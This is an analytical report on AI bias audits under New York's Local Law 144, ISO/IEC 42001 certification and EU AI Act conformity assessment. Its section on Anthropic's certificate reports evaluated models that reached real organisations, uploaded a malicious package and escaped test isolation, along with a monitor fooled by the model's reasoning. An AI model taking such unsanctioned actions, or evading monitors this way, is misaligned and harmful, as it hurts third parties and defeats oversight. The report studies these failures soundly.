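Companies were paying for bias audits before the law, and two of these audits led to disputes over what the companies could fairly claim afterwards. HireVue sells recorded video interviews and tests, both scored by software. In January 2021 it announced an audit by ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and said the audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, read the report and objected that ORCAA had examined only one use of the product, a set of ready-made tests for people early in their careers. The audit did not cover the analysis of applicants' faces, which had drawn most of the criticism and which HireVue was giving up.

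The second company, pymetrics, used online games to judge which applicants resembled an employer's successful staff. It promised to check its models against the four-fifths rule before employers used them. Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University examined the source code and data, and reported in 2021 that pymetrics was keeping this promise. They had much better access than most auditors get, but they did not investigate whether success in the games predicts job performance, or how the games treat disabled people. Pymetrics funded the work, and some of its employees co-authored the paper.

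Wilson's team stated clearly which questions its audit had asked. Critics were more worried that customers would hear only that a university had audited pymetrics for fairness. Official audits can be misunderstood in the same way. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their software wasn't sexist or racist, which the law has never required.

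Vendors and auditors have made similar claims since. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor marked software as having "passed" in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything. This is audit-washing, and it is easier because there is no official pass mark, so each auditor can set its own.

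### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested what an ordinary applicant could find out by having 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, looking for a bias audit and a notice telling applicants about the software. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers in case the search had missed anything.

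They confirmed 18 audits and 13 notices among the 391 employers, 11 of which had posted both. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students called the search time-consuming and frustrating. One employer had posted an audit with a long explanation of why the law didn't apply to it.

An outsider can't tell whether an employer with nothing on its website has broken the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They therefore don't conclude that hundreds of employers broke it. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that the software doesn't carry enough weight to count. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might send its notices by email, or have posted the audit where nobody could find it. It might also have seen the results and decided to hide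 them. Only some of these are violations. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published impact ratios probably make hiring software look fairer than it is. Only nine of the 386 were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the programs on the market, perhaps most, scored below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students started searching.

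Hiding a bad audit can be rational for an employer, because an applicant could use a published impact ratio of 0.6 as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost far more than the city's fines. Federal enforcement became less of a risk in April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal impact, but applicants can still sue.

Gerchick and colleagues found less favorable results in their larger collection, where 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be true because one audit can contain more than twenty ratios, so a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of audits. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, where the groups are smaller than in the overall comparison of men with women and chance matters more. Still, in 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio,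 a group of non-white applicants had a rate below four-fifths of a white group's, which chance alone is unlikely to explain.

### What the Comptroller found

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have found out which employers were breaking the law, but it mostly waited for complaints and did not receive many. Commissioner Mayuga told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

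The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective in report 2024-N-6, published in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's helpline, pretending to have complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these test calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Hoodline (2026) reports that DCWP received only two complaints about such software in the period. Even if the helpline had worked, so few complaints would be weak evidence of good behaviour by employers, because most applicants can't tell that software rejected them.

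DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. DCWP's reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. Both teams applied the same law to the same companies, so the difference in their findings shows that a clear written criterion achieves little if the people applying it lack training.

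The 17 are only potential violations, because the Comptroller can't rule on them. They also can't be used to estimate how common violations are, because DCWP took its 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Those lists left out employers that had published no audit, where the most serious violations would be.

DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and more technical advice. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, or to set up a way to find violators without relying on them. Timko and Schmidt, who report this reply, work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

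In 2026, under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, DCWP gained a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients in November, advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools. But the proposed DCWP rules it describes cover hidden fees and customer-service chatbots, not bias audits, and its advice is not evidence that DCWP has fined anyone for a missing audit. The city council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026). A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

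### What the law has achieved

The best case for Local Law 144 is that most of these criticisms depend on information the law produced. Before 2023, outsiders could rarely see selection rates for commercial hiring software. Gerchick and colleagues have put the results of 116 audits into a public dataset, where anyone can check their calculations or look for patterns they missed.

The law also gave a new profession regular work. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations, and some have done more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, written by auditors, treats a check on the company's governance and risk assessment as a prerequisite for a rigorous analysis of selection rates. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their firm, Eticas.ai,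 built to automate the required tests, and offer lessons to cities that want a better law.

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York City but still used it elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others have also given it up, even without enforcement. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers stop and discuss what their software does and whether they need it.

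Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made no difference. An employer that drops the software goes back to human recruiters, who may be more or less biased than the software, and no law requires the employer to publish the recruiters' selection rates. To measure the law's effect, researchers would need to know which employers use which software, and to compare their hiring before and after the law with hiring in a similar city without such a law.

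Several fixes would be fairly easy. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register each audit with the city before using the software, and the city to keep all the audits on one public page. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. This broader scope would remove most of the innocent explanations for a missing audit and cover both employers that give the same score 40% of the weight.

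They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, which is harder to get right. It would stop employers from publishing a ratio of 0.33 and continuing to use the software, but it would also penalize some of them for chance results in small groups and give all of them a reason to look for data that produces a better ratio. A city would first have to require separate results for each employer and enough applicants in each group to make the ratio meaningful.

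## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how a company manages AI

An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 checks how a company manages its AI without measuring how well the AI works. New York's auditors, by contrast, calculate ratios from a program's output and need not ask how anyone manages the program. ISO and the IEC published the standard in December 2023. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, calls it "AI's first global trust mark" and counts AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certificate's holders. CEPA adds that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

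### What the standard requires

The company first sets the scope of its management system, meaning the parts of the organisation and the AI systems it will cover. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what. The company must then carry out a risk assessment, which covers anything that could stop it from meeting its own objectives for AI, and an impact assessment, which covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society.

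The company chooses controls to deal with the risks. An annex to the standard lists 38, covering matters such as data quality, system testing, supplier behaviour and incident reporting. The company may leave some out, but it must record why. Internal auditors check the whole management system at planned intervals, and senior managers review the results. When something goes wrong, the company must correct it, look for the cause and find out whether the same problem exists elsewhere.

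The standard lets each company set its own level of acceptable risk, much as ForHumanity lets a company's ethics committee set the fairness threshold. Suppose two firms sell symptom checkers that each miss 2% of emergencies, but one firm's limit is 1% and the other's is 3%. Only the first has to improve its product or get a manager to accept the excess risk, but both can be certified. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from the context, a contract or, in the European Union, the law.

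The standard lets each company set its own limit because it has to suit hospitals, banks and video game makers, and no single limit would make sense for all of them. But the certificates will not help a customer compare the two symptom checkers, so the customer would do better to ask each firm for its limit.

### From the scope statement to the renewal

An insurer that uses 60 AI programs and wants a certificate would apply to a certification body and propose a scope, which might cover claims handling but leave out marketing. Real certificates are also limited in scope. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* refers customers to the certificate for a list of the services it covers, and Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* names the Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI.

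The first audit has two stages. The auditors begin by reading the insurer's documents to judge whether it is ready for the second stage. If it has never held an internal audit or a management review, they will probably postpone that stage. In the second stage, they interview staff and follow particular cases through the records to check whether staff do what the documents describe.

Like other auditors, they work from samples. If six of the 60 programs have no impact assessment and the auditors pick eight programs at random, there is about a 41% chance that all eight will have one. The auditors would then correctly report that they found no gaps in their sample.

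Auditors call any gap they find a nonconformity. One missing assessment would normally be minor, but if hardly anyone at the insurer did the assessments, the nonconformity would be major, because it would cast doubt on whether the management system works at all. The insurer has to fix any major nonconformity before it gets the certificate, but for a minor one it only needs an acceptable plan. Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

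The certificate typically lasts three years. The auditors return each year for a surveillance visit to check part of the management system and follow up earlier nonconformities, and they do a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. The insurer might introduce a dozen new programs between two visits. If the management system deteriorates badly, the certifier can suspend the certificate, withdraw it or reduce its scope. Customers usually see only the certificate and not the audit report, so they can't tell an insurer that passed easily from one that had to fix many problems first.

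### A poor impact assessment that conforms

One of the insurer's programs flags claims that might be fraudulent, and staff investigate those claims before paying. The table shows what the auditor might see for this program.

| What the standard requires | What the insurer shows the auditor | Does it conform? |
|---|---|---|
| A process for assessing effects on people and society | A two-page procedure stating who fills in the form and when | Yes |
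| The consequences of intended use and foreseeable misuse | "Honest customers may wait longer. Staff may trust the flag too much." | Yes |
| Attention to the technical and social context | "Used on home-insurance claims in Britain, with trained staff" | Probably |
| A record of the results | A completed form, signed and dated | Yes |
| Use of the results in the risk assessment | An entry in the risk register: "Delayed payment: low" | Yes |

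Suppose the program flags 400 honest claims a year, each of those customers waits six weeks for money to repair a home, and the program flags claims with foreign documents three times as often as others. Nobody at the insurer has counted these cases, so "low" is a guess. The assessment is poor, but the standard does not prescribe a method for estimating impact or require the insurer to test the program on honest claims before filling in the form.

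A good auditor would ask what "low" was based on. The auditor could report a nonconformity if the insurer's own procedure required a test that nobody had done, or if complaints had accumulated and nobody had revised the form. Holding companies to their own procedures puts the more ambitious ones at a disadvantage. An insurer whose procedure requires testing every program on 5,000 past claims can fail for testing only 3,000, while one whose procedure requires "discussion by qualified staff" can hardly fail. ISO and the IEC have published separate guidance on how to do impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, but a company doesn't have to follow it to get the certificate.

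One remedy would be to report two findings. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper on AI that controls physical machines, notes that the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. Its method keeps the auditor's finding on conformity and adds a separate diagnosis of how much assurance the evidence provides. It illustrates the method with Cruise, whose driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023. For the insurer, a second finding might read "nobody has tested the claim that the impact is low", which would be far more useful to a customer than the certificate.

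### Who checks the certifier

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets the rules for certifiers. ISO (2025) published it with the IEC in July 2025, and it adds AI-specific requirements to the general ones for certifiers of management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces many of these requirements. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, but the technical expertise needed for a particular client can be divided among the audit team. Together, the team must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that allowed it.

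A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even under a different name. During an audit it may point out what could be improved but may not recommend a specific solution. The Alliance for Audited Media advises publishers on closing the gaps it finds and then certifies those publishers, which these rules would not allow.

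National accreditation bodies check whether certifiers follow the rules by reading their procedures and sending assessors to watch their auditors at work. UKAS, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, watched audits in Britain, the United States, China and India during a pilot programme. The first group in the pilot included seven certifiers. BSI, the British Standards Institution, was the first to gain accreditation. CEPA dates this to January 2026, although BSI (2025) announced it on 17 November.

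American accreditation started earlier. The ANSI National Accreditation Board had already accredited Schellman, an American firm, when Schellman certified Anthropic in January 2025. The AI-specific rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, were not yet final and came out six months later.

A firm without accreditation can also sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A BSI press release, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, warns of a possible "wild west" of unchecked audit providers. BSI would profit if customers avoided those competitors, but the concern is reasonable. An unaccredited certificate can name the same standard and look just as official, although no outside body has checked whether the auditors understood AI, spent enough time on the audit or wrote the client's documents themselves. A customer who distrusts the result has no accreditation body to complain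 to.

Lack of accreditation doesn't prove that an audit was bad. BSI's auditors were presumably just as competent the day before UKAS accredited them. PECB Insights' *Assuring Trust in AI*, whose publisher sells training and certification, advises companies to use an accredited certifier because buyers and regulators often give little weight to certificates from other certifiers. A buyer can look for the accreditation body's mark on a certificate and then check that the certificate is still valid, for example in Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*.

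### Anthropic's certificate and its test incidents

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 and described it as independent validation of "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". It listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements.

Eighteen months later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases. In each test, the model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a partner firm called Irregular had built the test environment, and a misconfiguration in it left the connection open. The models ran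 without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

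In a separate incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions during a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that these actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported some less serious cases, including a few on American government websites.

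Whether these incidents count against the certificate depends first on its scope. Anthropic's announcement does not state the scope but directs readers to the certificate in the company's online Trust Center. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) does not state it either. An Anthropic support article lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface that lets other companies build on its models. This suggests that the certificate covers how Anthropic manages those products, but leaves open whether it also covers tests of unreleased models on a partner's computers.

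If the tests were outside the scope, the incidents reveal very little about whether Anthropic deserved its certificate. They do show that a customer could infer little from the certificate, because the announcement describes testing and monitoring in general terms and an ordinary reader would assume that this included tests of dangerous abilities.

If the tests were within the scope, the incidents are evidence of a gap in the management system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run with third parties. An auditor could have asked for proof that someone had checked Irregular's environment for open connections. But the first audit can't have covered these tests, because Anthropic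 did not begin its cybersecurity evaluations until February 2025, the month after it announced the certificate. The earliest opportunity would have been a surveillance visit, and the auditors would still have had to include the tests in their sample.

Even then, a gap in the system would not prove that Anthropic had failed to meet the standard, because the standard does not specify how many layers of defence a test environment needs. The incidents also cannot show that certification makes no difference. Anthropic looked for incidents of its own after one at OpenAI, which CEPA also lists as a certificate holder, so comparing the two companies does not show what an uncertified company would have done.

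### Finding and correcting failures

A management system is supposed to detect failures as well as prevent them, and the evidence on detection is mixed. Anthropic's own monitoring missed the first three incidents when they happened. The company searched for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By then, Anthropic's earliest known incident was about six months old. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either, so the incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer without OpenAI's disclosure.

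Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking. It began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It found the three incidents on 24 July, started notifying the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Anthropic found that one in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator it had asked to investigate.

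It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. Using Claude to look for its own misconduct is an obvious weakness, especially as Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. The search still found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

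This is close to what the standard requires after a failure, which is to correct it, find the cause and look for similar cases. Anthropic added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape from a test, and moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation. It also asked its partners to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to tell the model which targets are off limits.

The company also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. A company that cared only about its reputation would probably have kept the first explanation.

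An outside auditor would still have questions, because nearly all of this comes from Anthropic's own account and a new rule may not work in practice. The company had already run into this problem with the environments in which it trains its models. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems, but human reviewers later dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. The next surveillance auditor could pick twenty recent evaluations and check whether anyone had tested the isolation before each one.

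Anthropic does not mention its certificate in the July or August report. Certifiers can carry out a special audit between the annual visits, but customers can't tell from these reports whether Schellman did so or whether it considered the incidents relevant. A short public note from Schellman on both points would make the certificate more informative.

Counting disclosed incidents would also be a bad way to judge certified companies. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it kept looking, and a company that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to disclose.

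### Are certified companies any different?

Researchers have started to study the standard, but they do not seem to have compared certified AI companies with similar uncertified ones. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way of scoring the risks of AI systems, cites several studies in favour of the standard, including one on how adopting it can improve a company's ethical governance and readiness for digital change. Better governance might well reduce harm, but it does not show that harm has fallen.

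Simply comparing certified companies with uncertified ones would be misleading, because a company that volunteers for an audit is probably better organised than one that doesn't. Researchers would need to follow companies from before they were certified and compare them with similar companies that applied later. They have studied older management standards this way, using records of workplace injuries. To do the same for AI, they would first need certified and uncertified companies to record harm in the same way.

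## The EU AI Act: checking products against fundamental rights

No law requires a company to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the European Union's AI Act will require companies to check certain AI products before selling them, using criteria meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Fundamental rights are those EU law guarantees to people, such as privacy, a fair trial and freedom from discrimination. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules for high-risk products will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

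The procedure comes from product safety. A lift manufacturer shows that its lift meets EU safety requirements, puts the CE mark on it and may then sell it anywhere in the Union. The AI Act uses the same method for products that could lead to someone being unfairly denied a job or a loan.

### Who does the checking

An AI system can count as high-risk either because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because the Act lists its use in Annex III. The list covers biometrics (such as face recognition), critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and the courts and elections.

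Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The Act calls this company the provider and an employer that uses the program a deployer. The provider must manage the program's risks, examine its data for bias, write technical documentation, and make the program log its operation. It must give employers instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy and security. It also needs a quality management system to keep meeting these requirements.

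Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product meets these requirements. For the CV program, the provider does this alone, through a procedure called internal control. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own documentation to judge whether the program complies. It also checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the program after sale match that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and enters the program in an EU database.

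The CE mark means that the provider takes responsibility for the claim that its product meets the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers use internal control for every listed use except biometrics, which means they check their own products. Auditors call this a first-party assessment. It does not involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. A CE mark on a program that grades exams, rates borrowers or helps to assess asylum claims will therefore normally involve no independent audit. If a notified body did take part, its identification number follows the letters CE, so buyers can tell the difference.

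Providers of biometric systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise a notified body must assess their quality management system and technical documentation. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority carries out the assessment instead. AI in a medical device goes through the usual assessment for medical devices, which often involves a notified body and also covers the AI requirements.

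Lawmakers limited outside checks partly because certifiers had little experience with AI. The Commission may extend them to the other listed uses after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough competent notified bodies. It will have little evidence of how well internal control works until providers have used it for a few years.

### What following a standard proves

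Words such as "appropriate" in the Act leave a provider unsure what to build, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The Commission asks two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, and national electrotechnical committees.

Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities assume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they find evidence that it doesn't. Standards remain optional, but *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that a provider that doesn't follow them must explain how else it will meet the requirements. Most companies will probably choose to follow the standards and gain the presumption.

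The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. By that October they had finished one harmonised standard, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October. The standards on risk management, bias and human oversight were still drafts that autumn.

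EN 18286 gives a provider a presumption that its quality management system complies with the Act, which is little evidence of whether the CV program discriminates. The October 2025 draft, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines quality as compliance with the law and leaves out the customer expectations that ordinary quality standards include. A table in the draft matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no presumption under the Act.

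The draft gives weight to rights in some places. It counts interference with a fundamental right as harm, and its definition of severity considers whether the harm can be undone and whether it affects children. It also lists ways to verify that a provider has controlled a risk to rights, including consulting the people who might be affected, testing in real conditions and asking independent experts. But the list is in a note on what verification "can include", so it does not require the provider of a hiring tool, for example, to consult any job applicants.

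### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The missing standards helped to delay the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start of the rules for AI in products under EU safety law from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for the listed uses would have applied. The regulation attributes the delays to late standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

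Companies had a fair complaint, since many had expected to comply by following standards that did not yet exist. But missed deadlines at two private associations had also helped to delay legal protection for job applicants by sixteen months.

Some applicants will wait longer, because the high-risk rules won't apply to a CV program first sold in November 2027 unless the provider significantly changes its design after the rules take effect. The provider can keep selling new copies under the same exemption. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for complying, 2 August 2030. Software companies redesign their products often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives them a reason to release early and to describe later changes as minor.

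The Omnibus also made one kind of self-assessment harder for outsiders to question. A provider may decide that a program with a listed use isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider must document its reasons and register the program, but the public entry no longer has to summarise those reasons. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment. The CV program wouldn't qualify for this exemption, because the Act always treats a program with a listed use as high-risk if it profiles people.

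### Human oversight, from the Act to the evidence

Article 14 of the Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The table traces that requirement to the draft standard on human oversight, whose contents appear in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The evidence in the last column is invented.

| What a person must be able to do under Article 14 | What the draft standard covers | What the CV program's provider might show |
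|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Interpretation tools and training material | A manual warning that scores are unreliable for people with career breaks |
| Stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much | Awareness of automation bias and tests for it | A trial with 40 recruiters |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | A requirement for each of the three functions | Test logs in which recruiters restore rejected applicants |
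| Intervene or stop it | Moving the system to a safe state | A test in which the stop button halts all rejection emails |

A tester can check the last two rows in an afternoon. The trial is harder to judge. Suppose each recruiter reviews 50 applications, including ten strong ones that the provider has deliberately ranked near the bottom. Recruiters who can't see the ranking pick out eight of the ten on average, while those who can see it pick out three. When the provider adds a warning to the screen, the three rises to five. This is evidence that the warning helps, but Article 14 sets no minimum for "effective" oversight, so the trial can't establish whether five is enough.

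The draft also covers cases in which a person can't technically intervene in real time, and it counts retrospective review as a type of oversight. If the CV program rejects 5,000 people overnight, a recruiter could review some of the rejections in the morning. Whether that is acceptable is an ethical question about what a wrongly rejected applicant is owed, but the provider would deal with it while classifying risks and reaction times.

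When a system identifies people at a distance, the Act itself requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt the police and the migration and border authorities where they consider this requirement disproportionate. The draft adds mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent of each other. An assessor can easily check that two people confirmed a match, but this doesn't show that they looked carefully or that the image was clear enough to judge.

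The provider does all this before the sale, so these checks can't show what employers will do with the program. For example, an employer could buy a program with an excellent override button but give recruiters only ten seconds per applicant, which is too little time to judge when to use it. Employers have their own duties, which VDE, a German engineering association, lists as following the instructions, putting the oversight measures into practice, checking that input data is suitable, and suspending use if something goes wrong.

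### When a judge's question becomes a number

Replacing legal judgement with a technical criterion matters even more for discrimination. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Greek rule that police recruits had to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule was the same for everyone but excluded far more women than men. EU law treats that as indirect discrimination unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary to achieve it. The Court accepted the aim of a capable police force but doubted that the height rule was necessary, since a test of physical ability could serve the same aim while disadvantaging women less.

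The Greek case concerned one rule for one job, but the CV program's provider has hundreds of customers with different jobs to fill, and it must decide which risks are acceptable before it sells to any of them. The draft risk-management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risks but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider might decide that the program must advance women at no less than 85% of the rate for men. If it then tested the program on 20,000 old applications and got 88%, it would record the risk as acceptable.

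Suppose another version of the program would predict job performance equally well and reach 97%. Both versions meet the provider's 85% criterion, but a court could well find the first unjustified because the second is possible, just as the fitness test counted against the height rule. The Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, so a strict authority could also object, but only if somebody had looked for the better version. A program can also fail the criterion and still be lawful if the gap comes from a qualification the job requires.

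Discrimination law is also less tolerant of rare failures than safety engineering is. A lift manufacturer can accept a tiny chance of an accident, because no lift is perfectly safe. But if a program rejects an applicant because of her religion, she has a legal claim even if the program treated the other 9,999 applicants fairly.

According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the scope of the draft standard on bias includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Discrimination law also forbids bias that both companies accept. The word "includes" leaves room for the standard to cover such bias too, and the final version should do so explicitly.

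Turning a balancing judgement into a procedure can sometimes be reasonable. EU lawmakers themselves publicly settled the conflict between protecting privacy and testing for bias. Under the Omnibus, a provider may use sensitive data, such as people's religion or ethnic origin, to test for bias only if other data, including synthetic data, won't do. It must secure the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Another condition forbids access by "other parties". Read literally, this would prevent an outside auditor from recalculating the provider's figures from the original data.

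### Who should write the standards?

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius's *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) predicted much of this. They wrote that standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making" would occur, and that after the usual industrial lobbying the results might look quite different from the law's requirements. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are unelected, and most engineers have no training in human rights law.

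Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the AI standards committees were heavily skewed towards the technology industry. Before publishing, the group had asked the European Commission why there were no minutes of meetings and no list of participants. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) said that transparency was a key principle of standardisation. It added that CEN-CENELEC reminded participants of its code of conduct at every meeting, but a code of conduct doesn't let outsiders see who argued for which wording.

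The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry after the group complained. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman's office announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Outsiders have some influence over the standards. The European consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), though the national standards bodies vote on the final text. The public could comment on the human-oversight draft in Germany until 7 October 2026, but DIN charges at least €105.20 for a copy. In 2024 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to give access to four harmonised standards, most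 of them on toys, because such standards form part of EU law. That reasoning gives people affected by AI standards an equally good claim to read them.

One defence of the standards is that they can prescribe a process and leave the value choice visible. The draft on risk management does this to some extent. If the CV program's provider has written down "85%", an official can ask why it wasn't 95%, which is harder when the choice appears only in the code. But rejected applicants won't normally see the figure, because the Act doesn't require providers to publish their technical documentation. National equality bodies can get the documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. Requiring providers to publish their acceptability criteria would make the defence much stronger.

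Defenders also point out that the decisions of CEN and CENELEC aren't final. The presumption of conformity can be overturned, and discrimination law applies whether or not a product has a CE mark. A market surveillance authority can order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. But these safeguards depend on someone noticing a problem, and New York's experience suggests that rejected applicants rarely will.

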